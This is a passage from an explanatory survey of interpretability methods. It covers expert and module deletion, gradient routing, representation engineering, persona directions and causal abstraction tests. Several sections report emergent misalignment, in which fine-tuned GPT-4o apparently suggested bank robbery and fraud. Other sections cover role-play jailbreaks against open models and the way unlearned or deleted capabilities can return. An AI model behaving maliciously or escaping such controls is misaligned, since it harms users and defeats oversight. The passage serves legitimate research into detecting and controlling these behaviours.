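An expert that receives few tokens can look specialised by chance. If a fifth of all tokens come from legal text, an expert that receives ten tokens at random has about a 12% chance of getting at least four legal ones. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) therefore compares each expert with a simulated one that receives tokens at random. It also checks which words an expert's output makes more likely, because an expert may receive tokens from one subject without adding anything specific to that subject.

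The expert may also be too large a unit. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found neurons specific to one subject inside experts that serve several. In every subject and layer tested, some experts contained more than their share of these neurons. The boundary that developers drew around an expert therefore only partly matches the division of labour in the model.

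We cannot tell from routing figures whether removing an expert would damage one skill or many. To find out, someone would have to remove the expert and test a wide range of skills, as Han and colleagues did with neurons.

### Removing a dangerous module

In 2021, Richard Ngo suggested that developers find the module responsible for a dangerous trait, such as deception, and set its weights to zero. His proposal depends on such a module existing. Removing it would probably damage useful skills as well, so developers would then train the model further and hope that it recovered those skills without fully rebuilding the module. He also raised the possibility, which he called highly speculative, of training a system to misbehave in limited ways so that it develops a module for misbehaviour that developers can remove.

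For the plan to work, the module has to exist, developers have to be able to find it, and it must not grow back.

The ablation results for language and reasoning give some support to the first premise, because removing a small set of neurons can damage one kind of skill and mostly spare the others. But those domains are as broad as "social reasoning", and none of the 46 tasks was about the model's own deception. A model probably uses the same neurons to work out what a user believes, whether it is going to correct the belief or exploit it. If so, deleting those neurons would remove an ability needed for honest conversation, and there may be no smaller group used only for deception.

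Even when a trait has its own neurons, it is hard to find them all. The classifiers for hallucination neurons selected rather different sets from one training run to the next, and a model may have a second route that takes over when the first is removed. A coarse map could miss the second route because that route has no noticeable effect while the first is working.

Developers could avoid searching for a module by deciding in advance where a function will go. Gradient routing is a way to do this during training. Normally every example adjusts all of a model's weights, but here developers label some examples, such as texts about a dangerous subject, and let these adjust only a chosen region of the network.

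A model with two weights shows what this changes. Let c be 1 when a text is about the dangerous subject and 0 otherwise, and let the model's response be

response = uc + vc

where u is the weight in the chosen region and v is the weight outside it. Training aims for a response of 1 when c is 1, and both weights start at 0. Ordinary training raises both weights equally until each is 0.5, so deleting u leaves half the response. If texts on the subject can adjust only u, then u rises to 1 and v stays at 0, and deleting u removes the response completely.

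Labels are rarely complete, though. Suppose half of the dangerous texts have no label and adjust both weights. Then u rises twice as fast as v, they stop at about 0.67 and 0.33, and deleting u leaves a third of the response. Real networks may do better. The method's developers reported in 2024 that it could localise an ability even when they had labelled only some of the relevant data, and that ablating the region removed the ability. But gradient routing has to be used during training, so it is no help with a finished model. Labelling every example that might teach a model to deceive is also much harder than labelling texts about a dangerous subject.

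The last premise is the weakest. In the same small model, any further training on dangerous texts after u is deleted will raise v to 1. The function returns because training still rewards it and another weight is available. Real models behave similarly. In 2024, researchers pruned the neurons for a concept from language models and retrained the models, which soon recovered, with the concept now in other neurons. In another study that year, researchers applied methods meant to make a model forget a set of facts, then fine-tuned it on some of them. The model also recovered facts that were not in the fine-tuning data, which suggests that the methods had hidden the knowledge but left most of it in the weights.

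Ngo expected that developers would do the further training on more trustworthy text. That is a sensible precaution for a narrow subject, since a model can hardly relearn a recipe for a poison from texts that don't contain one, as long as the deletion was complete. It helps less with the pursuit of goals, which Ngo also hoped to remove. Many useful tasks require a model to pursue a goal over many steps, so the training that restores its usefulness would also reward the trait developers had just deleted.

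### Locating and changing

Even an accurate map of a model does not necessarily show developers where to intervene. In Hase and colleagues' experiments on GPT-J, causal tracing showed where the model held a fact but gave almost no information about which layer was best to edit. Similarly, fine-tuning the tables linked to a skill worked about as well as fine-tuning random ones.

Changing a model's answer by editing one layer doesn't show that the answer was stored there, because the edit only has to alter the signal somewhere along its path. For example, if a signal of 1 passes through weights of 2 and 3, the output is 6, and doubling either weight changes it to 12. Similarly, an edit to an early layer of GPT-J can change what all the later layers receive, no matter where the original fact is strongest.

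Deletion is just as flexible in a single chain, because setting either weight to zero stops the signal. But suppose two parallel chains each output 6, for a total of 12. Doubling one weight in one chain raises the total to 18, while setting that weight to zero leaves 6. So developers can often replace an answer by changing one convenient place, but to remove an ability they have to find every chain that carries it. Success at editing facts is therefore weak evidence that they could delete a dangerous module.

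### Boundaries and interfaces

The measures described so far assume that networks have boundaries to find. *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, a post on an AI alignment forum, argues that networks must have them, because parts with different specialities that work together have to send each other messages, and a message is useful only if its meaning stays the same. The post compares the parts to a customer and a sculptor. If "number 1" means a horse today and a lion tomorrow, the sculptor can't fill the customer's order. When the range of sculptures is large enough, specifying the number of figures, their heights and their expressions separately is easier than numbering every sculpture, so the messages acquire a format.

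Anyone who learned such a format could read every message that uses it, including those on subjects they had not studied. The post therefore recommends studying the interfaces before the inner workings of the parts. It also predicts that edits to the interfaces will have fewer side effects, since an interface exists to carry information from one part to another.

A commenter who had spent five years reading the source code of MySQL, a widely used database, disagreed. One function in it is more than 1,500 lines long, refers to hundreds of variables and runs during almost every search of the database. Programmers had spent 20 years making it faster, and the commenter thought it had ended up this way because the easiest improvement is usually to reuse whatever variable is at hand. Training also improves a network through small local changes. If two distant pieces of information would make a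 neuron more useful, training will connect it to both, even if this blurs the boundaries between modules.

Another commenter replied that the function is only a small part of the database, so the program as a whole is still modular. The programmers had also marked five phases within the function, and each of its conditions uses only a handful of the available variables. In code without modules, a typical condition might depend on most of them. This is a fair answer about MySQL, but people wrote those phase markers to help one another, and training gives a network no reason to add such markers. The second commenter admitted that nobody has a good definition of the natural parts of a program. Without one, almost any working system could count as modular.

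The claim about interfaces is easier to defend than the claim about boundaries. Later layers can use what earlier layers write to the residual stream only if it means much the same thing each time, whether or not the neurons fall into neat groups. But people may not be able to read a consistent format, and a model could use a different format for every pair of parts. According to the post, some parts will probably develop their own ways of reading the model's knowledge of the world. If they do, learning one format would not help much with learning the next.

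Researchers have decoded at least two message formats that cover many cases: the curve that represents line lengths in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the formula that binds words to their grammatical roles. For both formats, they could predict the effect of changing a message without first defining the boundaries of the parts that send and receive it.

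## Traits and shared workspaces as units of explanation

Some researchers study a model's behaviour as a whole rather than the parts of its network. They search its activations for a trait such as honesty or malice, and often find a single direction that tracks it.

### Representation engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, gave this approach its name. To find a direction for honesty, a researcher can give a model the same tasks twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. The researcher records the residual stream, h, at one layer and subtracts one average from the other:

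v = (average h when honest) − (average h when dishonest)

The researcher can then read the concept by measuring the value of a new activation along v, or steer by adding some multiple of v:

h′ = h + αv

Suppose the residual stream had only two entries, with averages of (4, 1) for honest answers and (1, 2) for dishonest ones. Then v is (3, −1). The midpoint of the two averages scores 6, so any activation that scores below 6 is on the dishonest side. A new activation of (2, 2) scores 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4. Adding half of v moves it to (3.5, 1.5), which scores 9 and is on the honest side.

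Zou and colleagues mostly used a variation on this, which takes the difference within each pair of prompts and finds the direction that best captures those differences. It usually needs 5 to 128 examples. They tested a truthfulness direction on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. Across three Llama 2 chat models, the answer the model assigned the highest probability was right 32% of the time on average. Choosing the answer that scored highest along the direction raised this average to between 57% and 61%, depending on which examples the researchers had used to find the direction.

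The researchers concluded that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth and sometimes knowingly depart from it. That goes a little too far, because part of the gain came from asking a better question: asking the models to rate each answer's truthfulness in words gave 47%. The direction might also track what a well-informed person would say, which is hard to distinguish from truth on a test like this.

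Zou and colleagues call their approach "top-down" because they start from a concept people care about and look for it in the activity of a whole layer, while a "bottom-up" approach starts from neurons and their connections. The contrast comes from neuroscience, where some researchers explain thought by the connections between individual neurons and others by patterns of activity across large populations of them. Zou and colleagues also doubt that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, because networks often keep working after researchers remove an entire layer. But self-repair and parallel routes would also keep a network working, and circuits can describe both.

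### Malice after training on insecure code

The best-known case of a trait that seems to belong to a whole model is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They used 44 of the original test prompts, such as a question about what the model would do if it ruled the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical; a desire for more power wasn't enough. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o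 answered a request for ways to make money quickly with suggestions that included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

How often this happens depends on the model and the training data. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after narrow fine-tuning. Its answers were still coherent 99% of the time, so the training had not simply broken it.

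In control experiments, fine-tuning GPT-4o on correct answers in the same subjects did not make it malicious, so neither the subject matter nor fine-tuning in general was responsible. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became malicious to a similar degree, so the effect does not depend on undoing safety training.

The researchers also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a score for each answer instead of examples to copy. Rewarding wrong answers made it malicious as well. In the earlier experiments, another model had written the bad answers, and the trained models might have picked up traces of a malicious character from its writing. The o3-mini result makes that explanation less likely, because a score carries far less information than a written answer. The malice probably draws on something the model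 had already learned.

### Characters from the training data

To find out what that was, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million entries on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They measured how active each entry was on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and steered the model with the 1,000 entries whose activity had risen most. They then kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

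The most effective entry is active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Several other entries relate to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made its answers malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed malicious answers.

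Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the characters a model learns to imitate during its first training on large amounts of text, some of whom are villains. In their account, fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad advice strengthens whatever makes that advice more likely. Strengthening one villainous character does this for every example, but it also brings out that character's views on other subjects, such as ruling the world. The reasoning models' chains of thought sometimes included references to playing a "bad boy" persona, which fits this account.

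The researchers picked the ten entries for their large effects, so it isn't surprising that steering with them works. The toxic persona's activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, which is more impressive. This entry became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers until 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

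But a single persona does not account for all of the misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with an entry for satire did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model had the same mixture of faults as any single entry. Further training can also remove the general misalignment while leaving some of the original habit. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The persona may therefore explain how the bad behaviour spread, but not the insecure code itself.

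Later research supports the general account and traces the characters to likely sources in web text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with single features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and lowered it to near-normal levels in misaligned ones. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely source of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

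A direction found by examining a malicious model may only describe how that model has changed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by finding a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists, and it compares their effects with those of an equal number of random directions. Both steps strengthen the case that the persona is a cause of the malice.

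*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests a rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep different characters distinct, instead of just making the villains more prominent. The paper proposes an experiment that could separate the two explanations, in which researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful examples while also training it to answer questionnaires in each character as it did before. If the model's usual character still became harmful, the shift would not depend on losing the distinctions between characters.

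### Persona vectors and the Assistant axis

Wang and colleagues searched a large dictionary for directions after the model had gone wrong. Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, start with a trait already named. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, an automated procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It collects activations with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between the two averages. Developers can then use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract it to suppress an unwanted change from fine-tuning. Later researchers made ten vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits, one for each end of each trait, and found that adding vectors combines their effects.

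Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked where a model's usual character lies among all the characters it can play. They used three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters and a list of 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts. For each role, they tried five sets of instructions with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. Another model judged which answers were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations for those. The axis at each layer is

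axis = (average for the usual Assistant) − (average across the roles)

They also found the direction along which the roles differ most, without using the Assistant's activations. This direction was similar to the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. Characters such as bards and ghosts are at one end, and reviewers and consultants are at the other. Resemblance to the Assistant therefore seems to be the main difference between characters in these models, although a list with fewer fantastical roles might have given another result.

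Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt other identities. Researchers told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked its name. It normally identified itself as Qwen, a language model. With some steering, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical writing in the models.

The models also moved along the axis without steering. They stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away when a user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. To see whether this matters for safety, Lu and colleagues asked Qwen to play a role and then asked it a harmful question. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more likely the second was to be harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Position on the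 axis therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Much of the rest depends on which character Qwen plays. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

To stop the drift, the researchers used a rule that changes an activation only when it has moved too far:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, a vector of length 1, h · v is the activation's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the rule adds 2v, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. This makes the method less intrusive than adding the same direction to every activation.

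The rule reduced harmful answers to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no measured loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the settings that did best on these tests, so the trade-off may be a little worse on new ones. The jailbreaks originally worked between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so at least a quarter of attempts probably still worked. Because the rule only keeps the model near its usual character, it can't correct a fault in that character.

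### A shared workspace

A model's activations also hold information it is currently using, such as the intermediate steps of a calculation. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, suggests how a brain might share such information. It proposes that many specialised processes work at the same time, mostly outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace they can all use.

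In July 2026, Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic reported something similar in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to find the concepts a model is in a position to talk about, whether or not it does. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream at one position would affect the final layer at that position and all later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

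J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Combining J with the model's last multiplication, which scores each token, gives a direction for each token at each layer. The "spider" direction, for example, makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to say "spider" at some point. The averaging removes effects peculiar to one prompt. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. The J-space is their name for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can reproduce.

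Most of the evidence comes from experiments that swap one concept for another inside the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the "spider" direction is active in its middle layers even though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A swap exchanges the activation's strengths along "spider" and "ant", so that 3 and 0 would become 0 and 3, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then answers "6". On 50 questions of this type, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

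A workspace should also make the same information available for many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" made Sonnet give China's capital, language and continent instead of France's. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

The most informative experiment compares two parts of the same representation. The researchers found a direction for each unspoken concept by another method, averaging activations over different prompts that imply it. They then split this direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, or 6% when the researchers also stopped the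 concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. The model therefore seems to reason mainly with the small part inside the J-space, even though it holds most of its information about a concept outside it.

The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. About 25 of its directions are usually active at once, and it has the properties of a workspace only from a little over a third of the way through the layers to just before the end. These figures do not tell us what share of the model's work happens outside it, because a small signal can have large effects. Experiments on particular tasks are a better guide:

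- When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was answering questions about a Spanish passage, it said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it went on writing fluent Spanish.
- The model could break lines at the right width without any character count appearing in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared there, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65.
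- Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position hardly affected multiple-choice questions or judgements of sentiment. A version that covered more layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero and made translation and summaries worse than Haiku 4.5's.

The second result fits the earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks line length as a position on a curve. A model can apparently use such a curve for a routine task without putting the count into a form it can report.

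Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study. Its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, as developers of the brain theory that inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they exchanged several rounds of questions with an Anthropic researcher and that the study changed partly in response. Their commentary is therefore informed but not entirely independent of the study.

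Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings do not show that Claude has subjective experiences, or that it lacks them, and the Anthropic researchers also take no position. They acknowledge important differences from the brain theory, in which separate processors compete for the workspace and the workspace sends information back to them in loops. The researchers did not find clearly separate processors, and information moves only forwards through a model's layers while it produces a token. The results are thus evidence for a shared format but not for distinct modules that use it.

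Some of the findings also depend on how the researchers defined their terms. The lens selects directions for their effect on the words the model produces, so the finding that these directions control the model's reports is partly true by construction. The findings about unspoken reasoning are less open to this objection. The researchers also suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that does not need the J-space, which would make it trivially true that automatic tasks work without it.

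The lens can also miss concepts because it only has directions for single tokens. Many concepts take more than one word, and the model may represent a concept in a way that doesn't match any token. The failed swaps with numbers could mean that the model calculates outside the workspace or that the lens found the wrong directions.

### Wide influence, little structure

Malice is abstract and can affect almost anything a model writes, but it does not necessarily need a large structure. The toxic persona is one direction in one layer of GPT-4o. Turner and colleagues looked for the simplest way to produce emergent misalignment, and trained a minimal add-on to a single weight matrix.

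These directions are in some ways less compact than they look. They affect behaviour only because later layers respond to them, and Lu and colleagues had to limit drift in several layers at once to get a useful effect. Their best settings limited it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Finding such a direction doesn't necessarily explain the trait. A thermostat's setting predicts and controls the temperature throughout a house, but someone who understands only the thermostat can't say how the boiler works or why one room stays cold. The toxic persona does give a reason why training on bad car advice leads to suggestions of bank robbery, but it doesn't show how GPT-4o's later layers turn the direction into a particular answer. Wang and colleagues say that finding this out may require studying circuits.

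Trait directions can also be unreliable controls. Zou and colleagues note that a fixed direction pushes activations the same way for every input. They got much stronger results by calculating a new direction for each input from two contrasting versions of the prompt. A direction can also be a perfect detector and still steer the model the wrong way, as Galeone and colleagues' detector of invented places did.

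The effects also vary between models. Steering away from the Assistant led Qwen to adopt mostly human identities, Gemma mostly non-human ones, and Llama both about equally. Nobody could have predicted these differences knowing only that a direction meant "unlike the Assistant". Directions may also fail on new subjects, as the hallucination classifiers did.

Malice after narrow fine-tuning is a favourable case for explanation by traits. Wang and colleagues note that they already knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that reliably produced it. They could also compare the model with a copy from before the short fine-tuning. A model that deceived people for practical advantage, without resembling any villain in its training text, might not activate the toxic persona.

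## How to test whether a unit is the right one

Before comparing units, we need to know what each one is supposed to explain and what result would be evidence against it, because they can explain different things. We can use a trait direction to predict what a model will do even if we don't know how the model does it. A circuit can let us trace the steps behind one answer, but we may not be able to predict the next answer from it.

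### Three levels of description

David Marr's three levels of analysis separate what a system computes, the procedure it follows and its physical form. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) proposes using these levels to organise research on artificial networks as well as brains.

We can make claims about a language model at three levels. "It writes grammatical sentences" describes what the model computes. "It finds the subject, works out whether it is plural and chooses the verb to match" describes a procedure. "These neurons encode the number of the subject" describes the physical form, which for a network means its neurons and weights. The 200 agreement neurons in Llama 3.1 8B support a claim about physical form, so it isn't surprising that the procedure remained unclear after they were found.

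The candidate units fit the levels roughly as follows.

| Unit | Level it mainly serves | What it can tell us |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Physical form | which parts carry a signal |
| Feature | Procedure | what information the model represents |
| Circuit | Physical form, or procedure if its parts have meanings | how one part affects another |
| Module | Physical form | where a kind of work happens |
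| Trait | What the model computes, or procedure if a direction stands for it | what the model tends to do |

A module may contain thousands of neurons, but a map of modules, like a list of neurons, shows where something happens.

He and colleagues think interpretability research has concentrated on physical form and neglected what models compute. They would usually start by studying the behaviour carefully. For example, a language model can solve simple ciphers, and a researcher might look for a circuit that decodes them. But training rewarded the model for predicting likely text, so it may work partly by finding a likely message. A researcher who missed this could spend a long time searching for the wrong procedure.

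The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has argued that researchers should start with the hardware rather than with behaviour, because everyday psychological words such as "memory" may not match anything in the brain. Likewise, "deception" might not match anything in a language model. Marr's levels only sort claims, so we still need a way to test whether a network follows the procedure that someone attributes to it.

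### Swapping a partial sum

Causal abstraction provides such a test. Suppose someone claims that a network adds three numbers by first finding a + b and then adding c. The network has two neurons,

h₁ = a + b + c

h₂ = a + b − c

and its output is h₁. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the neurons have activations of 6 and 0. On 4, 5 and 6, they have activations of 15 and 3. If the claim is right, we should be able to take the partial sum from the second run, which is 9, put it into the first run in place of 3, and get 9 + 3 = 12.

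| What we copy from the second run | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| neuron h₁ | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| neuron h₂ | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| the direction (h₁ + h₂)/2 | 12 | 6 | 12 |

The direction passes the test and neither neuron does, because half the sum of the two neurons is a + b and half their difference is c. The swap changes a + b from 3 to 9 and leaves c at 3, so h₁ becomes 9 + 3 and h₂ becomes 9 − 3. The layer represents the partial sum, but no single neuron does, so a researcher who tested only neurons would have missed it.

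The general definition needs two translations. One, τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the simpler description. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the description. The description is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(network after i) = description after ω(i)

In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate and then intervene on the description. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose this as an account of what it means for any system, including a brain, to carry out a computation. They add that we must first decide which translations to allow.

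The main example is a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs match, meaning that the objects are identical in both pairs or different in both. The obvious procedure is to check whether the objects in each pair are identical and then compare the two results. In earlier work, researchers had trained a small network on the task and looked for this procedure inside it. They found no set of neurons that matched the intermediate results, but after rotating the layer's activations, they found directions that did.

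A description that passes the test may not be the only one that does, or the best one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a network and a description can agree under interventions even if we don't know where the network represents each variable. To find that out, we also have to match each variable to its own part of the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that there may be several ways to do this for the same network and description. According to *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), even a list of only inputs and outputs counts as a causal abstraction, although it leaves out everything in between.

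### When the mapping does the work

Researchers rarely know in advance which direction to swap. A common method, distributed alignment search, adjusts a mapping between the network and the proposed algorithm until swaps in the network produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. The score is the share of new swaps that produce the predicted answer.

A mapping that is too flexible could produce the right answers whatever the network does. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. It must be possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as it is for texts. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct and have, for each possible output, some state that produces it. The network also needs enough layers and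 neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, if every input produces a different pattern in a layer, the mapping can determine the input from the pattern. It can then compute the algorithm's output after the swap and put the layer into a state that leads to that output. The network only has to turn that state into an output.

The proof assumes that the network solves the task, but the experiments suggest that even this assumption may be unnecessary. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The researchers fitted a simple algorithm for this task to language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With complex mappings, the algorithm perfectly fitted models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the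 algorithm still fitted them after training, though less well.

One reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In the same experiments, linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only late in training, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance. But this restriction is justified only if the model represents the variable linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a large pretrained language model represents nonlinearly, although researchers had found one in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. A linear mapping can pick out all six dimensions of the curve that represents character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which makes that curve a less serious problem for the restriction.

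Another reply is to test the mapping on inputs unlike those it was trained on. If the mapping has found something the model uses, it should still work when the names in a sentence change. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the mapping on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with another. They conclude that generalisation should have a central role in this kind of analysis. Geiger and colleagues also recommend judging questions about implementation by generalisation and prediction.

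As a further precaution, researchers can fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the network, with random weights. If it fits just as well there, the result is no evidence of what the network has learned.

### Variables the network ignores

Even a linear mapping can find a variable that the network never uses. Suppose our adding network has a fourth input, d, and a third neuron, h₃ = d, which has no effect on the output. Someone claims that the network computes d and a + b + c − d, then adds the two. This roundabout method gives the right answer.

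To test the claim, we run the network with inputs of 1, 2, 3 and d = 10. The neurons h₁ and h₃ have activations of 6 and 10, so the second quantity is 6 − 10 = −4. We then replace the 10 with 20 from another run and hold the second quantity at −4. If the claim is right, the output should be −4 + 20 = 16. In the network, the swap sets h₃ to 20 and h₁ to 16, so the output is 16 and the claim passes. But changing the input d from 10 to 20 leaves the output at 6, so the link between d and the output exists only in the mapping.

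The original claim about a + b does better. Changing the inputs 1 and 2 to 4 and 5 gives 12, just as the swap did. But h₂ has no effect on the output either, and h₁ adds all three numbers in a single step. So the layer contains the partial sum and the output depends on it, but we shouldn't conclude that the network computes a + b first and adds c afterwards.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found this problem in real language models. They trained a mapping on Pythia-1b, a billion-parameter model, to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb is singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have. When they swapped the supposed variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the model shifted towards plural verbs. The mapping was linear, only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It also worked on sentences it had not been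 trained on, so testing on held-out examples is not always enough.

A rule linking gender to verb number is too odd to fool anyone, but their other main case is more plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might keep track of whether to carry a one. If so, copying the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible mapping could. This looks like a success until one examines how the mapping did it:

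- The direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changes the answer by ten. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, the corresponding directions lined up.
- Removing both dimensions that the mapping used barely affected the model's accuracy at addition, which fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%.
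- The researchers could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which makes no sense if it is the model's own carry variable.

The researchers acknowledge that other parts of the model might have compensated for the removal, so the ablation alone is not conclusive. Llama may still have a carry variable in another place or form. But the results do show that a high score for swaps is weak evidence without checks of this kind.

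### Prediction on new inputs

A good unit should let us predict what the model will do in cases we didn't use to find the unit. It fails if, in those cases, predictions based on it are no better than predictions based on a simpler rule or on randomly chosen units.

Joshi and colleagues separate three kinds of prediction with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate them with a model's refusals:

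- **Association:** certain activations go together with refusal. This lets us detect refusals, but it doesn't show that the activations cause them.
- **Intervention:** changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This establishes an effect on the prompts tested, but not that we have found the whole mechanism or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks.
- **Counterfactual:** on one particular prompt that got past the model's training, a certain change would have made it refuse. Even if this is true, it may not apply to other prompts.

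Evidence for one kind of prediction doesn't necessarily support another. Rerunning a prompt with one activation changed can answer a simple counterfactual question. It is harder to find out what would have happened if the model had recognised a request as harmful, because the researcher has to be sure that the edit changed only whether the model recognised the harm.

Predicting a model's behaviour isn't enough to explain it. A second neural network could learn to predict the model's answers, but we still wouldn't understand how either network produced them.

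### Short descriptions

He and colleagues mention simplicity, alongside prediction and control, as a common measure of understanding. A useful description is shorter than what it replaces. A fair comparison counts everything needed to use the description, including its exceptions and the mapping between it and the network. The unit fails this test if all of that takes as much space as a record of the activations.

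If the length of the mapping counts as part of the explanation's length, there is much less to gain from fitting an arbitrary algorithm to a network, because a mapping that performs the computation in the network's place will be long. A bare list of inputs and outputs also fails because, although it has no intermediate variables, it needs a separate entry for every possible input.

Sometimes a short description with a few errors is better than an exact one. Suppose a network trained to compare pairs of shapes treats two slightly different shapes as identical, and so gives a wrong answer. We could describe its procedure as "check whether the shapes are identical", which doesn't fit this case, or add the exception so that the description always fits. But with the exception included, the network is just following its procedure when it gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues point out that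 on many accounts, a part of a system can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. The simpler description lets us say that the network mistook one shape for the other, which also explains the wrong answer.

Shortness can mislead as well, as with the single SAE entry for "blue square".

### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has argued that a coarse description can be more informative about causes than a fine one, an idea known as causal emergence. His measure, effective information, is the amount we learn about a system's next state from knowing which state we put it in, if we choose that state uniformly at random.

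Suppose a system has four states. A, B and C all lead to A, while D leads back to D. If we put the system into each state a quarter of the time, it goes to A three-quarters of the time and to D the rest. Each state has only one possible successor, so the effective information is just the uncertainty about which successor we will see:

−(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25) ≈ 0.81 bits

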